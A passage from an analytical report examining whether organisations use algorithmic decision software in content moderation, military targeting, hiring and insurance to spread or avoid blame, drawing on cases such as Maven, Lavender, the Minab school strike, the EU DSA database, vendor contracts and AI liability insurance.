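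The industry usually calls software that leaves the last step to a person "decision support", a label that protects the vendor better than the buyer. When challenged, SCHUFA, SafeRent and Workday all said that their customers decide. A buyer that hoped to blame the software would therefore find its own vendor arguing that the buyer was responsible. So buyers either overlook this or expect the software to protect them outside court, perhaps from a superior or an applicant who never sues.

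Workday's November filings give a rough indication of demand. Fewer than one in five of the employers the plaintiffs applied to had turned on a disputed feature, although any customer of Workday's recruiting service can use Candidate Skills Match. If employers badly wanted to shift some of the responsibility for rejections to software, more would presumably have turned on these features. Employers that left them off also gave up any time savings, so some may have distrusted the scores or worried about being sued.

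## Case records in content moderation and military targeting

Content moderation and military targeting both involve huge numbers of decisions, and the people who check the software's output often have only seconds for each. An employer filling one vacancy could read every application if it had to, but no social media company could read every post, and no army could study a thousand targets closely in a single day. The people affected rarely see the case record. Someone whose video is removed usually gets a short notice, and a family whose home an air force has bombed may never get an explanation.

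Content moderation and military targeting differ in stakes and in law. Mistaken strikes can't be undone the way a platform can restore a post it wrongly removed. US law protects platforms from most lawsuits over what they remove or leave up, while the EU's Digital Services Act makes them give reasons and hear complaints. The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, but foreign civilians have almost no way to sue US forces for damages. In both fields, decision makers mainly fear blame from governments, journalists and superiors, and rarely from the person harmed.

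Records from content moderation and military targeting show what organisations wanted their software to do, how people used it, and whom they blamed when something went wrong. The records contain no direct evidence that a wish to avoid blame motivated any purchase.

### From classifier to removal to appeal

Large platforms often build their own classifiers, the programs that sort posts into permitted and prohibited, so the buyer is the platform's management and the vendor is its engineering team. Other companies use outside tools, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which finds known images of child abuse, or Perspective, a Google product that scores how "toxic" a comment is. Many platforms also hire contractors to supply human moderators. A manager who commissioned a classifier in-house can't blame a software company for a bad removal, but can still blame the algorithm or the contractors.

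*Algorithmic content moderation* (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020) distinguishes two techniques. Matching software computes a digital fingerprint of each upload, called a hash, and looks for it in a database of known material, so it mostly repeats a decision that somebody has already made about the same image or video. Prediction software learns general patterns from posts that people have labelled and uses them to estimate how likely a post that nobody has judged is to break a rule.

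In 2018, Facebook used a tool that scored posts on how likely they were to support terrorism, and specialist reviewers saw the highest-scoring posts first. Facebook removed a post without review when the tool's confidence was so high that the company expected the tool to be more accurate than its reviewers. Users can appeal removals. In the EU, platforms must handle these appeals free of charge and may not decide them by automated means alone. When software removes a post outright, a person therefore gets involved only if the user later complains.

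Copyright holders who use YouTube's Content ID system upload their music or films and decide in advance whether to take down matching videos or collect a share of the advertising revenue. Someone who has lawfully used a short extract may need months and legal help to get a video restored. YouTube began experimenting with such systems in 2006, as legal pressure grew, and the media company Viacom sued it in 2007. Gorwa and colleagues describe the result as heavily favouring the copyright holders whom YouTube wanted to pacify. This is good evidence that a platform designed its software around the party most able to punish it. But Content ID doesn't hide who decided, since the copyright holder chooses what happens to a match.

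A database of terrorist material that Facebook, Google, Twitter and Microsoft set up does more to spread responsibility. By 2020, 13 companies used it. Each applied its own definition of terrorism, and Gorwa and colleagues could not establish whether reviewers at each company checked the hashes that the others had added. If they didn't, a platform might block a video because a competitor had classified it as terrorist, without anyone at either company considering whether the person posting it was a journalist reporting on the attack.

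The companies also had a practical reason to share hashes. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, people tried to upload copies of the video to Facebook about 1.5 million times in 24 hours. Software blocked about 1.2 million of those uploads before they appeared.

### Political choices that look technical

Gorwa and colleagues argue that automation can hide the politics of moderation even when it works well. Somebody has to decide which groups count as terrorist and which insults count as hate speech. Once engineers have built those decisions into training labels and hash databases, public discussion tends to turn to how well the software performs. Facebook, for example, reported that it proactively removed 99.6% of terrorist propaganda. The figure covered only Islamic State and al-Qaeda, so readers couldn't tell from it how Facebook treated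 more contested organisations, such as Kurdish or Kashmiri separatists.

A more accurate classifier makes this problem worse, because people stop noticing that anyone has made a rule. Gorwa and colleagues compare this to spam filtering, which now works so well that hardly anybody asks who decided what spam is. They also argue that automation seems scientifically impartial, especially compared with fallible human moderators, which appeals to platform companies and helps them treat their decisions as non-negotiable.

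Vesa and Tienari raised the same suspicion about organisations in general, and both versions have the same weakness. Gorwa and colleagues worked from press releases, company reports and journalism, which can show how companies talked about automation but not why their managers wanted it. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, mentioned AI dozens of times as a future solution when he testified to Congress in 2018. He was promising better results to politicians who were demanding them, not blaming a machine for a particular removal.

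Automation has also exposed some political choices. When Google released Perspective, outsiders typed in phrases and published the results. The word "Arabs" scored 63% toxic, while "I love führer" scored 3%. A human moderator could not have given consistent answers to thousands of test phrases. YouTube's software attracted similar criticism when it removed thousands of videos that activists had uploaded to document atrocities in Syria. A platform that wanted to avoid arguments by using a classifier would have to stop outsiders from testing it. Gorwa and colleagues report that the shared terrorism database was closed even to vetted researchers.

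### What the European database records

Since September 2023 the European Commission has published a database of the "statements of reasons" that platforms must give users when they remove or restrict content. It is the largest public record of automated decisions about individuals in either field. Each entry follows a form with 35 attributes. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025), which examines moderation around the 2024 European Parliament election, uses two of these attributes to distinguish automated detection from automated decisions. If software finds a post and a moderator removes it, only the detection is automated.

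The platforms fill in the form themselves, and their answers don't always match what they publish elsewhere. Facebook and Instagram described extensive use of fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but recorded no fully automated decisions in the database, according to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025). Users of either service therefore could not tell from the database whether a person had looked at their posts.

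The database entries understate the machine's part, so it is hard to read them as an attempt to blame the machine. A company worried about regulators may prefer to report human involvement, as the US immigration service did when it said its officers made the final detention decisions. But Facebook and Instagram disclosed the automation in another public document, which makes deliberate concealment less likely. They may have used different definitions in the two places. For instance, if an employee sets the confidence level above which software removes posts, one department could call the removals fully automated and another partly automated.

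The reasons platforms give often lack detail. Under the DSA, a statement must be as precise and specific as reasonably possible. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) points out that this standard has no benchmark, so the platforms effectively decide how much detail is enough. They must choose one of 17 broad categories, three of which are catch-alls, and may leave the more specific fields blank. Earlier research cited in the paper found that most entries simply cited a violation of the terms and conditions. A user who reads that learns little more than Mary Louis did when she was told that a screening service had denied her tenancy.

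*Record Sufficiency* (2026) tested the entries against ten questions about what a decision record should preserve. It examined one real statement from each of 25 platforms. A language model coded the statements, and the author checked the coding. Every statement named the platform that had made the decision and indicated whether the decision was automated. By Bovens's standard for organisations, this is a reasonable start, because a user or regulator knows which company must answer for the decision. The statements didn't identify the employee who approved the removal or set the threshold. The database has to exclude personal data, so it could hardly publish employees' names, but a platform could keep them internally.

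The same paper did not look at the notices users received, which may have contained more than the database entries. One statement per platform is also too few to show how often any platform gives poor reasons. The form is better evidence of how little a platform has to explain, because a platform can complete it correctly without recording anything that would let an outsider reconstruct why the software singled out one post and left up a similar one.

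### How much scale explains

Platforms may have automated moderation simply because they had so much content to remove and governments wanted it removed fast. Facebook removed more than seven million items supporting Islamic State or al-Qaeda in the second quarter of 2018, up from 1.9 million in the previous quarter. Large platforms promised to take down hateful posts within 24 hours under a 2016 code of conduct agreed with the European Commission, and a German law set similarly short deadlines. Gorwa and colleagues, who are critical of automation, accept that these demands effectively made automation necessary.

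Scale explains why Facebook needs software to find seven million items among billions of posts, but it might not explain using software to check them afterwards. If each check took a minute and a moderator worked 480 hours a quarter, about 240 moderators could have looked at every item before Facebook removed it. A company of Facebook's size can afford that, and Facebook did have reviewers assess most of the posts that its prediction tool flagged. The calculation would be very different for spam, where the numbers are much larger and a wrongful removal usually matters less. Having people check 1.2 million copies of the Christchurch video one at a time would also make little sense.

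A platform whose classifier looks for one kind of violation can name that violation in every notice with almost no extra work, so scale doesn't explain why the reasons are vague. There are other innocent explanations, since detailed reasons help spammers adjust their posts and the form doesn't require more detail. But a vague reason is also harder to contest, because a user can't show that her post complied with an unnamed rule.

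The database could help separate these explanations. If platforms were vague mainly to frustrate spammers, their reasons should be least specific for spam and fraud, whereas a wish to avoid arguments should make them least specific for political speech, where a precise answer would attract the most criticism. A researcher could compare the reasons given for spam and political speech within the same platform, though some political categories are harder to define, which would make the reasons vaguer even at an honest company.

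### How targeting software proposes and people approve

Armies buy targeting software from more conventional vendors. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, a US military platform whose main contractor is the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the system combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other intelligence on one map. AI models mark possible targets, and the system can then suggest and rank ways to strike a target.

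People are supposed to intervene at two main points. Analysts check whether the AI has labelled an object correctly, and someone with the authority to order a strike decides whether to go ahead. The software recommends and a person approves, as with a tenant score or a bail recommendation. But a person can approve a proposal without being able to check it. An analyst looking at an image can see whether the software has mistaken a bus for a missile launcher, but may not be able to tell whether a building that has been on a list for ten years still belongs to an armed force. Checking that requires the records behind the map.

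The military had well-documented reasons for buying Maven: it wanted to work faster and with fewer staff. Drones collected far more video than analysts could watch. Staff copied information by hand between eight or nine systems, according to a Pentagon official quoted by CSIS. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had used more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. That saving would justify the purchase for almost any commander, whether or not the software also offered protection from blame.

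Better protection for civilians is a less convincing reason for using Maven. CSIS suggests that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour, but its comparisons of staffing and speed do not measure mistakes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Harm increased after the military introduced it, although a change in tactics or in the number of strikes could also explain the increase.

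### Lavender and the twenty-second review

The best-known allegation of nominal human review in war comes from Yuval Abraham's article of 3 April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. According to Progressive Hub, which republished the article, its sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the army during the war in Gaza and worked with AI targeting. They described a system called Lavender that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the account, the scores ran from 1 to 100, the system marked as many as 37,000 people, and the army considered it about 90% accurate.

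According to the passage quoted by Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to examine the underlying intelligence or find out why the machine had chosen someone. One source described the staff as a "rubber stamp" and said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm the target was a man.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If the 90% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target was male would not have revealed that the system had wrongly marked a male police officer, relative or neighbour as a militant. The officer approving the strike would therefore have been formally responsible for an error he could not have found by following the procedure.

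The Israeli military denied the central claims in a statement that the Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The military said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. It added that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to assess the expected harm to civilians for each strike.

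Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the two accounts partly agree. In both, software sorts information before an analyst looks at it, but they differ over what the analyst did next. Both could be true if the directives demanded an independent examination and officers under pressure spent 20 seconds on it. The sources are anonymous, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that nobody can fully verify their claims without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) separately concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

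If the allegations are accurate, the officers had some protection from blame, largely because the army had approved the lists. An officer who followed them could tell a superior that he had followed orders, just as a Kentucky judge could cite the legislature. But the military insists in its statement that analysts must verify every target, so to people outside the army, an analyst who spent 20 seconds on one would look like the person who broke the rules. He would be in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, and whoever approved the lists and set the pace would be less visible.

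The published accounts give little support to the idea that the army wanted Lavender to diffuse responsibility. The article quotes a book by the head of an Israeli intelligence unit, who wrote before the war about a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets and wanted a machine to remove it. RUSI also concludes that the Israeli military's use of AI was more about speed than accuracy. An army that sees human approval as a bottleneck has a reason to shorten it even if no one is thinking about blame.

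### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 120 children. With Maven's help, the US military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, about one every 86 seconds.

The Pentagon began an investigation but had not released its findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis. Most of what is public about it comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg, whose report Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises. They described a series of failures:

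- By 2017, walls and separate entrances cut the school off from a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base, but US databases still listed the whole compound as military.
- In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system that had no connection to the main targeting database.
- Before the war, staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.
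- US Central Command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the site.

The officials also said some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected that. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with the company's contracts said the government kept primary responsibility for data quality.

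Both accounts may be right. Maven could have worked exactly as Palantir designed it and still recommended a school, because the record it received described a military base. Former officials similarly told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what they were programmed to do and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Some users thought the software performed the missing check, while Palantir considered it the customer's job, and this gap could have opened without anyone wanting it. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said they had already caught some anomalies.

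In September 2026, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that it amounted to the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission said the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). It had asked to meet US officials and received no response. The mission could reach this conclusion about the country without determining whether an analyst, a commander or Palantir had made the decisive mistake. Prosecutors, however, would have to identify individuals and show what each knew, and a commander who had relied on Maven's recommendation could argue that he had no reason to suspect the target was a school.

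So far, though, the US government has hardly used Maven as an excuse in public. President Trump first blamed Iran for the attack, then said in June that "nobody did that on purpose". The admiral in charge of Central Command told Congress that the attack "correlated" with a US strike. More than 120 House Democrats asked what part AI had played, and the Pentagon declined to answer while its investigation continued, although officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. A government can delay a report after any strike, whether or not it used AI. In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a human had made the final decision (EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026)). That is probably true, but it does not settle how much that human could have known.

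O'Connor also recalls the 1988 disaster in which the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. Militaries could blame frontline personnel long before they had AI, so a similar outcome after Minab would not by itself show that the software had shifted blame.

### What the military asked its vendor for

Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for harm-prevention features in AI tools and therefore don't get them. This is one expert's judgement, but it fits the features Palantir added after Minab, since the company evidently could build such checks once there was demand. In November 2026 TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) described how the company had begun to emphasize civilian protection in its marketing, in anticipation of a divided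 Washington. Palantir seems to respond to what its customers and their political overseers care about.

A buyer who doesn't ask for a warning about bad intelligence might be practising willful ignorance, since a commander who sees a warning and strikes anyway is in far more trouble than one who never saw it. But a department that measured success by the number of targets could also fail to ask. Former State Department official Steven Feldstein told O'Connor that the US used these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. Either motive could explain the cuts to the civilian harm teams, because those teams both slowed operations and produced evidence of mistakes.

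The Pentagon has also bargained for more control over its software. Maven's language features used Anthropic's AI model, Claude. When the two sides renegotiated their contract in 2026, CSIS reports, the Pentagon asked for the right to "any lawful use" and for the removal of limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic refused. A department that wanted a vendor to share responsibility for its decisions would have had some reason to keep the vendor's limits, because it could cite them later. The Pentagon evidently valued freedom of action more, but it may still not have intended to explain how it used that freedom.

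### Records of who approved what

Vendors also sell military software with the opposite promise, that it makes decisions easier to trace. When staff carry printouts between terminals, an investigator has to rely on their memories. If one program handles a target from detection to strike, it can log what each person saw, what they changed and when they approved it. Palantir made this argument when it launched its AI platform for defence in 2023, advertising a secure digital record of what operators do. Minab supports this argument to some extent, because the analyst's 2019 warning got lost between two systems that didn't share data.

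Such a log could also expose nominal review by showing that an officer approved a target 20 seconds after opening the file and never looked at the intelligence behind it. Whether the log makes anyone more accountable depends on who reads it and what else it contains. If it records only approvals, it leads an investigator to the officer who clicked. The investigator would also need records of who set the pace, cut the review team or failed to update the database.

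Under the AI principles that the US Defense Department adopted in 2020, its personnel remain responsible for the AI they use, and systems must be "traceable", with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. The traceability requirements mostly concern how developers build a system, and do not clearly oblige anyone to log each approval of a target. A separate directive, reissued in January 2023, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no minimum time or standard of evidence for that judgment. Because the directive is about weapons, it applies awkwardly to software that only proposes targets for people to approve.

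Even a complete log would usually be secret. Commanders and investigators could read it, but the families in Minab and most of the members of Congress who asked about Maven could not. Allstate's agreement with its regulators similarly left the company with detailed records of the Colossus tuning and the claimant with a form letter. A military buyer can therefore want excellent records and still be unaccountable to the people it harms. Its interest in logs is good evidence that it doesn't want to hide decisions from its own commanders, but weak evidence of whether it would object to outsiders reading the logs.

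## Surveys, contracts and insurance: what buyers say, sign and pay for

A manager who bought a scoring system to avoid blame has good reason not to tell a researcher, and even more reason not to say so in an email that a court might read. Some buyers may not recognise the motive in themselves. Surveys will therefore tend to understate any demand for protection from blame, and a survey in which nobody mentioned this motive would be weak evidence that buyers don't have it.

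Researchers can ask about embarrassing motives indirectly with a list experiment. Half of the managers surveyed read four ordinary reasons for buying software and report only how many apply to them. The other half read the same four plus a fifth, such as "it would be harder to blame me". If the first group averages 2.4 reasons and the second 2.6, the fifth reason applies to about 20% of managers, though none had to admit to it individually.

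Contracts and insurance premiums provide another check on what buyers say, because they involve money. A company that pays extra for the right to audit a vendor, or gives up a discount to avoid keeping logs, shows a preference it might not mention in an interview. But a small company usually has to sign whatever terms the vendor offers, so its contract may show little about what it wanted.

### What managers told the OECD

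Algorithmic management is the use of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, for example by allocating shifts, tracking location or penalising poor performance. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. Among the American firms, 90% used at least one such tool, compared with 79% of the European firms on average and 40% of the Japanese ones.

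Nearly two-thirds of the managers who used these tools reported at least one problem. The most common, reported by 28%, was that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. 27% said they could not follow the software's logic, and 27% said it did not adequately protect workers' health.

These answers suggest that many managers see diffusion as a problem, but they do not show that the people who chose the software agree. A mid-level manager may dislike unclear accountability because she expects to take the blame, while an executive two levels up is comfortable with it. The managers also answered by telephone (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025, *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace*), and few people would tell an interviewer that they enjoyed being hard to blame. The other 72% may have found accountability clear, or may never have encountered a wrong decision that raised the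 question.

Two other results are weak evidence against a strong demand for protection from blame. Sixty per cent of managers said the tools improved their decisions, partly by giving them more autonomy. Managers who wanted to shed responsibility should want less autonomy, since people are held responsible mainly for what they can change. Firms were also less likely to use software to penalise poor performance (14%) than to reward good performance (23%), although managers need an excuse more when they dock pay than when they award a bonus. But regulation and staff resistance could also explain that gap.

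Nearly 90% of managers said their firm had at least one safeguard, such as an audit, a complaint channel or an ethics officer. Guidelines were the most common safeguard. They are cheap, and a firm can issue them without naming anyone accountable for a particular decision.

### What AI professionals describe

Nguyen and colleagues interviewed 27 people for an average of 48 minutes each. Thirteen were technical specialists, seven were legal experts, and seven study or manage the social side of AI. The researchers found them through LinkedIn and personal contacts, and chose them for their experience of AI rather than for having bought a system. The interviews therefore show how professionals think accountability fails, but very little about what buyers want.

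The researchers sorted the causes of failure into nine categories:

- responsibility spread within and between organisations;
- actors that no one can punish;
- unclear or unknown rules;
- systems that nobody can explain or trace;
- machines' lack of moral capacity;
- decisions too fast, or systems too changeable, for people to oversee;
- accountability shifted to someone or something else;
- talk that presents AI as inevitable or ungovernable;
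- commercial pressure.

Blame deflection, part of the seventh category, covers disclaimers, terms of service and design choices that shift accountability to another company, the user or the software. One machine-learning engineer compared it to Boeing blaming a supplier, and said AI developers could likewise claim to be "just using someone else's component". Another interviewee called the general practice "accountability washing".

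The interviewees said much less about deliberate excuses than scholars do. Nguyen and colleagues coded 27 passages in the academic literature, but only four in the interviews, as describing talk that presents AI as beyond anyone's control. They coded 20 interview passages, and none in the literature, as describing people who were unaware of the standards that applied to them. The researchers warn that these counts do not measure how common the conditions are, and the interviewers had not set out to ask about most of them. People are also more likely to admit to ignorance than to making deliberate excuses. Even so, the contrast gives some support to the more innocent explanation, that records are poor because nobody knew they should keep them.

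### Who pays when the tool is wrong

A contract for decision software determines how the buyer and the vendor share the cost of a mistake. Many software providers use waivers or limits to reduce their liability, according to *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the Geneva Association, an organisation of insurers. Usually the vendor supplies a tool and the customer is responsible for its use, according to *Accountability Gaps*, an unsourced template for practitioners. The terms for Colossus and Maven were similar.

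A liability cap limits what a vendor will pay, often to the previous year's fees. An indemnity is a promise by either side to cover the other's losses from a particular kind of claim. Vendors may also make the customer promise to review the software's outputs before acting on them, and may restrict the customer's right to inspect the model.

In an invented example, a landlord pays $100,000 a year for a screening tool. Rejected applicants sue over the vendor's formula, and the landlord spends $2 million on the settlement and legal fees. The landlord then asks the vendor to contribute.

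| Terms and circumstances (invented figures) | Vendor pays | Landlord pays |
|---|---|---|
| Liability capped at one year's fees | $100,000 | $1,900,000 |
| Uncapped indemnity from a vendor that can afford it | $2,000,000 | $0 |
| Uncapped indemnity from a vendor with only $500,000 and no insurance for the promise | $500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Landlord broke its promise to review outputs and so loses its claim | $0 | $2,000,000 |

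With the cap, the landlord bears 95% of the loss even though the vendor designed the formula. A generous indemnity may not help much either. Armilla, a company that sells AI liability insurance, advises vendors to check whether their existing insurance excludes liabilities they have taken on by contract, which could leave their promises to customers uninsured.

The landlord promises to review outputs. If its staff have only seconds for each file, the review is nominal, and the vendor can use the broken promise to avoid paying.

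Caps also reduce the value of good records. To recover anything, the landlord may have to prove that the loss was caused by the vendor's formula rather than by the landlord's own cut-off or refusal to hear appeals. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a $2 million loss that is the vendor's fault. Records that would win the landlord its claim are worth up to $20,000 a year with an uncapped indemnity from a solvent vendor, but at most $1,000 with the cap. A landlord that can recover only a small part of its loss has little reason to pay for the evidence, even if it has no wish to hide anything.

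A liability cap normally binds only the two companies that agreed to it. Job applicants did not sign it and can still sue the vendor, so the vendor may want the customer to indemnify it. The law firm KMK Law, commenting on the Workday case, tells employers to read their vendor agreements carefully. Such cases could easily lead to further disputes over which company must repay the other.

A business can recover even less of a loss when it relies on open-source software. Nguyen and colleagues found that the AI agent OpenClaw depended on a five-layer supply chain, and that its standard free licence disclaimed all liability. This is reasonable for volunteers who give their work away, but a business that builds a paid product on such components may have nobody to share a loss with.

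Contracts like these are evidence against the idea that buyers pay vendors to take the blame. A buyer that accepts a low cap on the vendor's liability and promises to review outputs has taken on most of the legal responsibility in writing, so any protection from blame it gets has to work outside court.

A signed contract does not prove that the buyer liked its terms. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) analyses supply chains in which one company provides the data, another the model and a third the product. It argues that nobody planned these chains as a whole, and that this has encouraged assumptions of minimal responsibility, which benefit the more powerful participants. Large business customers can influence their suppliers, but smaller ones mostly can't. The strongest evidence of what buyers want would therefore be a contract in which a large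 bank could have demanded access to the vendor's records but chose not to.

### Policies that leave AI out

Until recently, most business insurance did not mention AI. The law firm Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* describes how cyber and professional liability policies could pay for losses involving AI because nothing excluded them. Insurers have begun to change this, saying that the systems are opaque and losses are hard to predict.

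In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Under the broadest, a company's general liability policy does not cover bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI (Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026)). An executive who had helped write the exclusions said in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

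These exclusions may not affect many of the systems that score people. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* distinguishes generative AI, which creates new content, from AI that processes data and makes decisions. An ordinary credit score belongs to the second group, while a language model that summarizes job applications might belong to the first, even if both lead to an applicant's rejection.

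In 2025 Berkley, an American insurer, introduced an "absolute" exclusion that goes much further. It applies to policies for directors and officers, professional liability, and managers of benefit plans. It removes cover for the use or development of AI, a company's AI procedures, and its breach of any legal duty concerning AI. A fairness opinion helps directors defend a decision, but relying on an AI recommendation could leave directors with this exclusion uninsured. That ought to make AI less attractive to them as protection against blame.

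Claims by rejected job applicants usually fall under employment practices insurance. Fenwick reports that similar absolute exclusions are appearing in those policies, and that a company could face such a claim even if it had only used a vendor's tool. The same tool could also lead to a privacy claim under a cyber policy and a shareholder claim under a directors' policy. If each insurer has narrowed its policy separately, the company may not be covered for any of these claims.

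An insurance policy that excludes all AI gives a buyer no reason to choose a traceable system, because untraceable systems are excluded too. It may even give the buyer a reason to keep poor records, because a detailed log could prove that the software caused a rejection and that the exclusion therefore applies. With sparse records, the buyer could say that an employee had decided. Insurers can investigate, and a buyer that lied would risk losing more than one claim, but the buyer's interest in knowing what the software did still conflicts with its interest in having the claim paid.

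### Policies that cover AI on conditions

Some insurers see an opportunity in the risks that others exclude. Armilla, which writes policies on behalf of underwriters at Lloyd's of London, launched its AI liability policy in April 2025. In January 2026 it announced limits of up to $25 million per organisation (Armilla (2026)). Its underwriters set prices after a technical review of each system, and the sectors it names include financial services and hiring (Armilla).

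In February, Armilla and the insurer Chaucer began offering a combined cyber and AI product. According to Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage*, rules agreed in advance determine which policy pays when a loss involves both. These rules address diffusion of responsibility among insurers, who could otherwise each argue that the other should cover the loss.

Another company, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), combines insurance with AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk", and that insurers can often require customers to take particular steps to get certified. According to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, the voice company ElevenLabs was the first to buy a policy backed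 by the certification, which involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks.

The standard makes logging mandatory. According to a copy published by myctrl.tools, logs should be detailed enough to support investigations and explain the system's behaviour, for example by recording its inputs, processing steps and outputs. Typical evidence is a screenshot of the logging settings or a few sample entries. This can show that a company has turned logging on, but not that anyone reads the logs or that they cover the decisions people later dispute.

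AIUC has more ambitious ideas for banks and other financial firms. In its 2026 response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, it recommended records of:

- inputs, outputs and retrieved content;
- each use of another program, with its results;
- the identities and permissions involved;
- human approvals, overrides and exceptions;
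- the resulting actions and their consequences.

For important or risky systems, AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* also calls for a named decision-maker, a list of remaining risks and an account of what changes would require a new review. Together these records would come close to making a decision traceable. The document advises against relying on a model's written reasoning, because that may not reflect how the model reached its answer. AIUC has a commercial interest in these recommendations because it sells this kind of assurance, but an insurer that approves unsafe systems also has to pay for the losses they cause.

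The broker LION Specialty says some insurers are starting to require documented AI governance as a condition of cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that governments should license independent verifiers and speed up auditable standards, because insurers can't price AI risks without inspecting them.

### Whether insurers would reward traceability

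An insurer seems to have reason to charge less for an AI system with good records. Jia and colleagues explain that insurers struggle without them because a company may become careless once it is insured, riskier companies are keener to buy insurance, and outsiders find it hard to check how a business manages its AI. Records help with all three problems. But they also help claimants prove their cases, and the insurer pays when claimants win.

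The earlier model of a purchase illustrates the conflict. For each decision, the buyer expected $900 of blame with a traceable system and $500 with an opaque one, and the traceable system's records were worth $150. Suppose all the blame is financial and an insurer agrees to pay 80% of it.

| Per decision (invented figures) | Traceable system | Opaque system |
|---|---|---|
| Blame left with the buyer | $180 | $100 |
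| Value of corrected errors | $150 | $0 |
| Net cost before the premium | $30 | $100 |
| Insurer's expected payments | $720 | $400 |
| Net cost if the premium equals those payments | $750 | $500 |

If the insurer charges the same premium for both, the buyer prefers the traceable system by $70, because the insurer takes on most of the blame that made opacity attractive. But an insurer that knows its future costs for each system should charge $320 more for the traceable one. The opaque system is then $250 cheaper, as it was without insurance.

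A cost-based premium would reverse this only if good records saved the insurer more than $250 per decision by preventing harm, defeating weak claims or reducing uncertainty. Courts could also reverse it by treating missing records as proof of fault. The insurer would then expect to pay $800 for the opaque system and would have to charge more for it. Insurance may therefore strengthen a legal rule that favours good records, but it cannot always replace one. Claimants also might not see the records, which under Allstate's settlement went only to the company and its regulators.

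### What buyers say they would pay

In October 2025 Jia and colleagues published a survey of 600 people who make or influence insurance decisions at companies in China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. More than 90% saw a need for insurance against generative AI risks. Over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for cover, but the researchers advise caution because this result is so high. Respondents did not have to pay anything, and the organisation that commissioned the survey represents companies that want to sell the insurance.

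More than 60% of medium-sized and large firms believed their existing insurance policies covered generative AI risks. Many may have been mistaken, and some could discover this when they renew.

The respondents most often wanted cover for cyberattacks, followed by liability to customers and suppliers. Fewer wanted cover for damage to their reputation. If they had been trying to avoid blame, they might have ranked reputation higher, though insurance buyers tend to think about losses that insurers can price.

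Wanting insurance is different from wanting to hide who made a decision, because insurance, like a fairness opinion, protects the buyer without making the decision anonymous. The policy names the insured company, and the insurer pays because someone has established a loss. A firm that can insure openly against damages has less need to avoid them by keeping poor records. Its managers may still want other protection, because insurance doesn't cover career setbacks such as a lost promotion.

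### What buyers require before they sign

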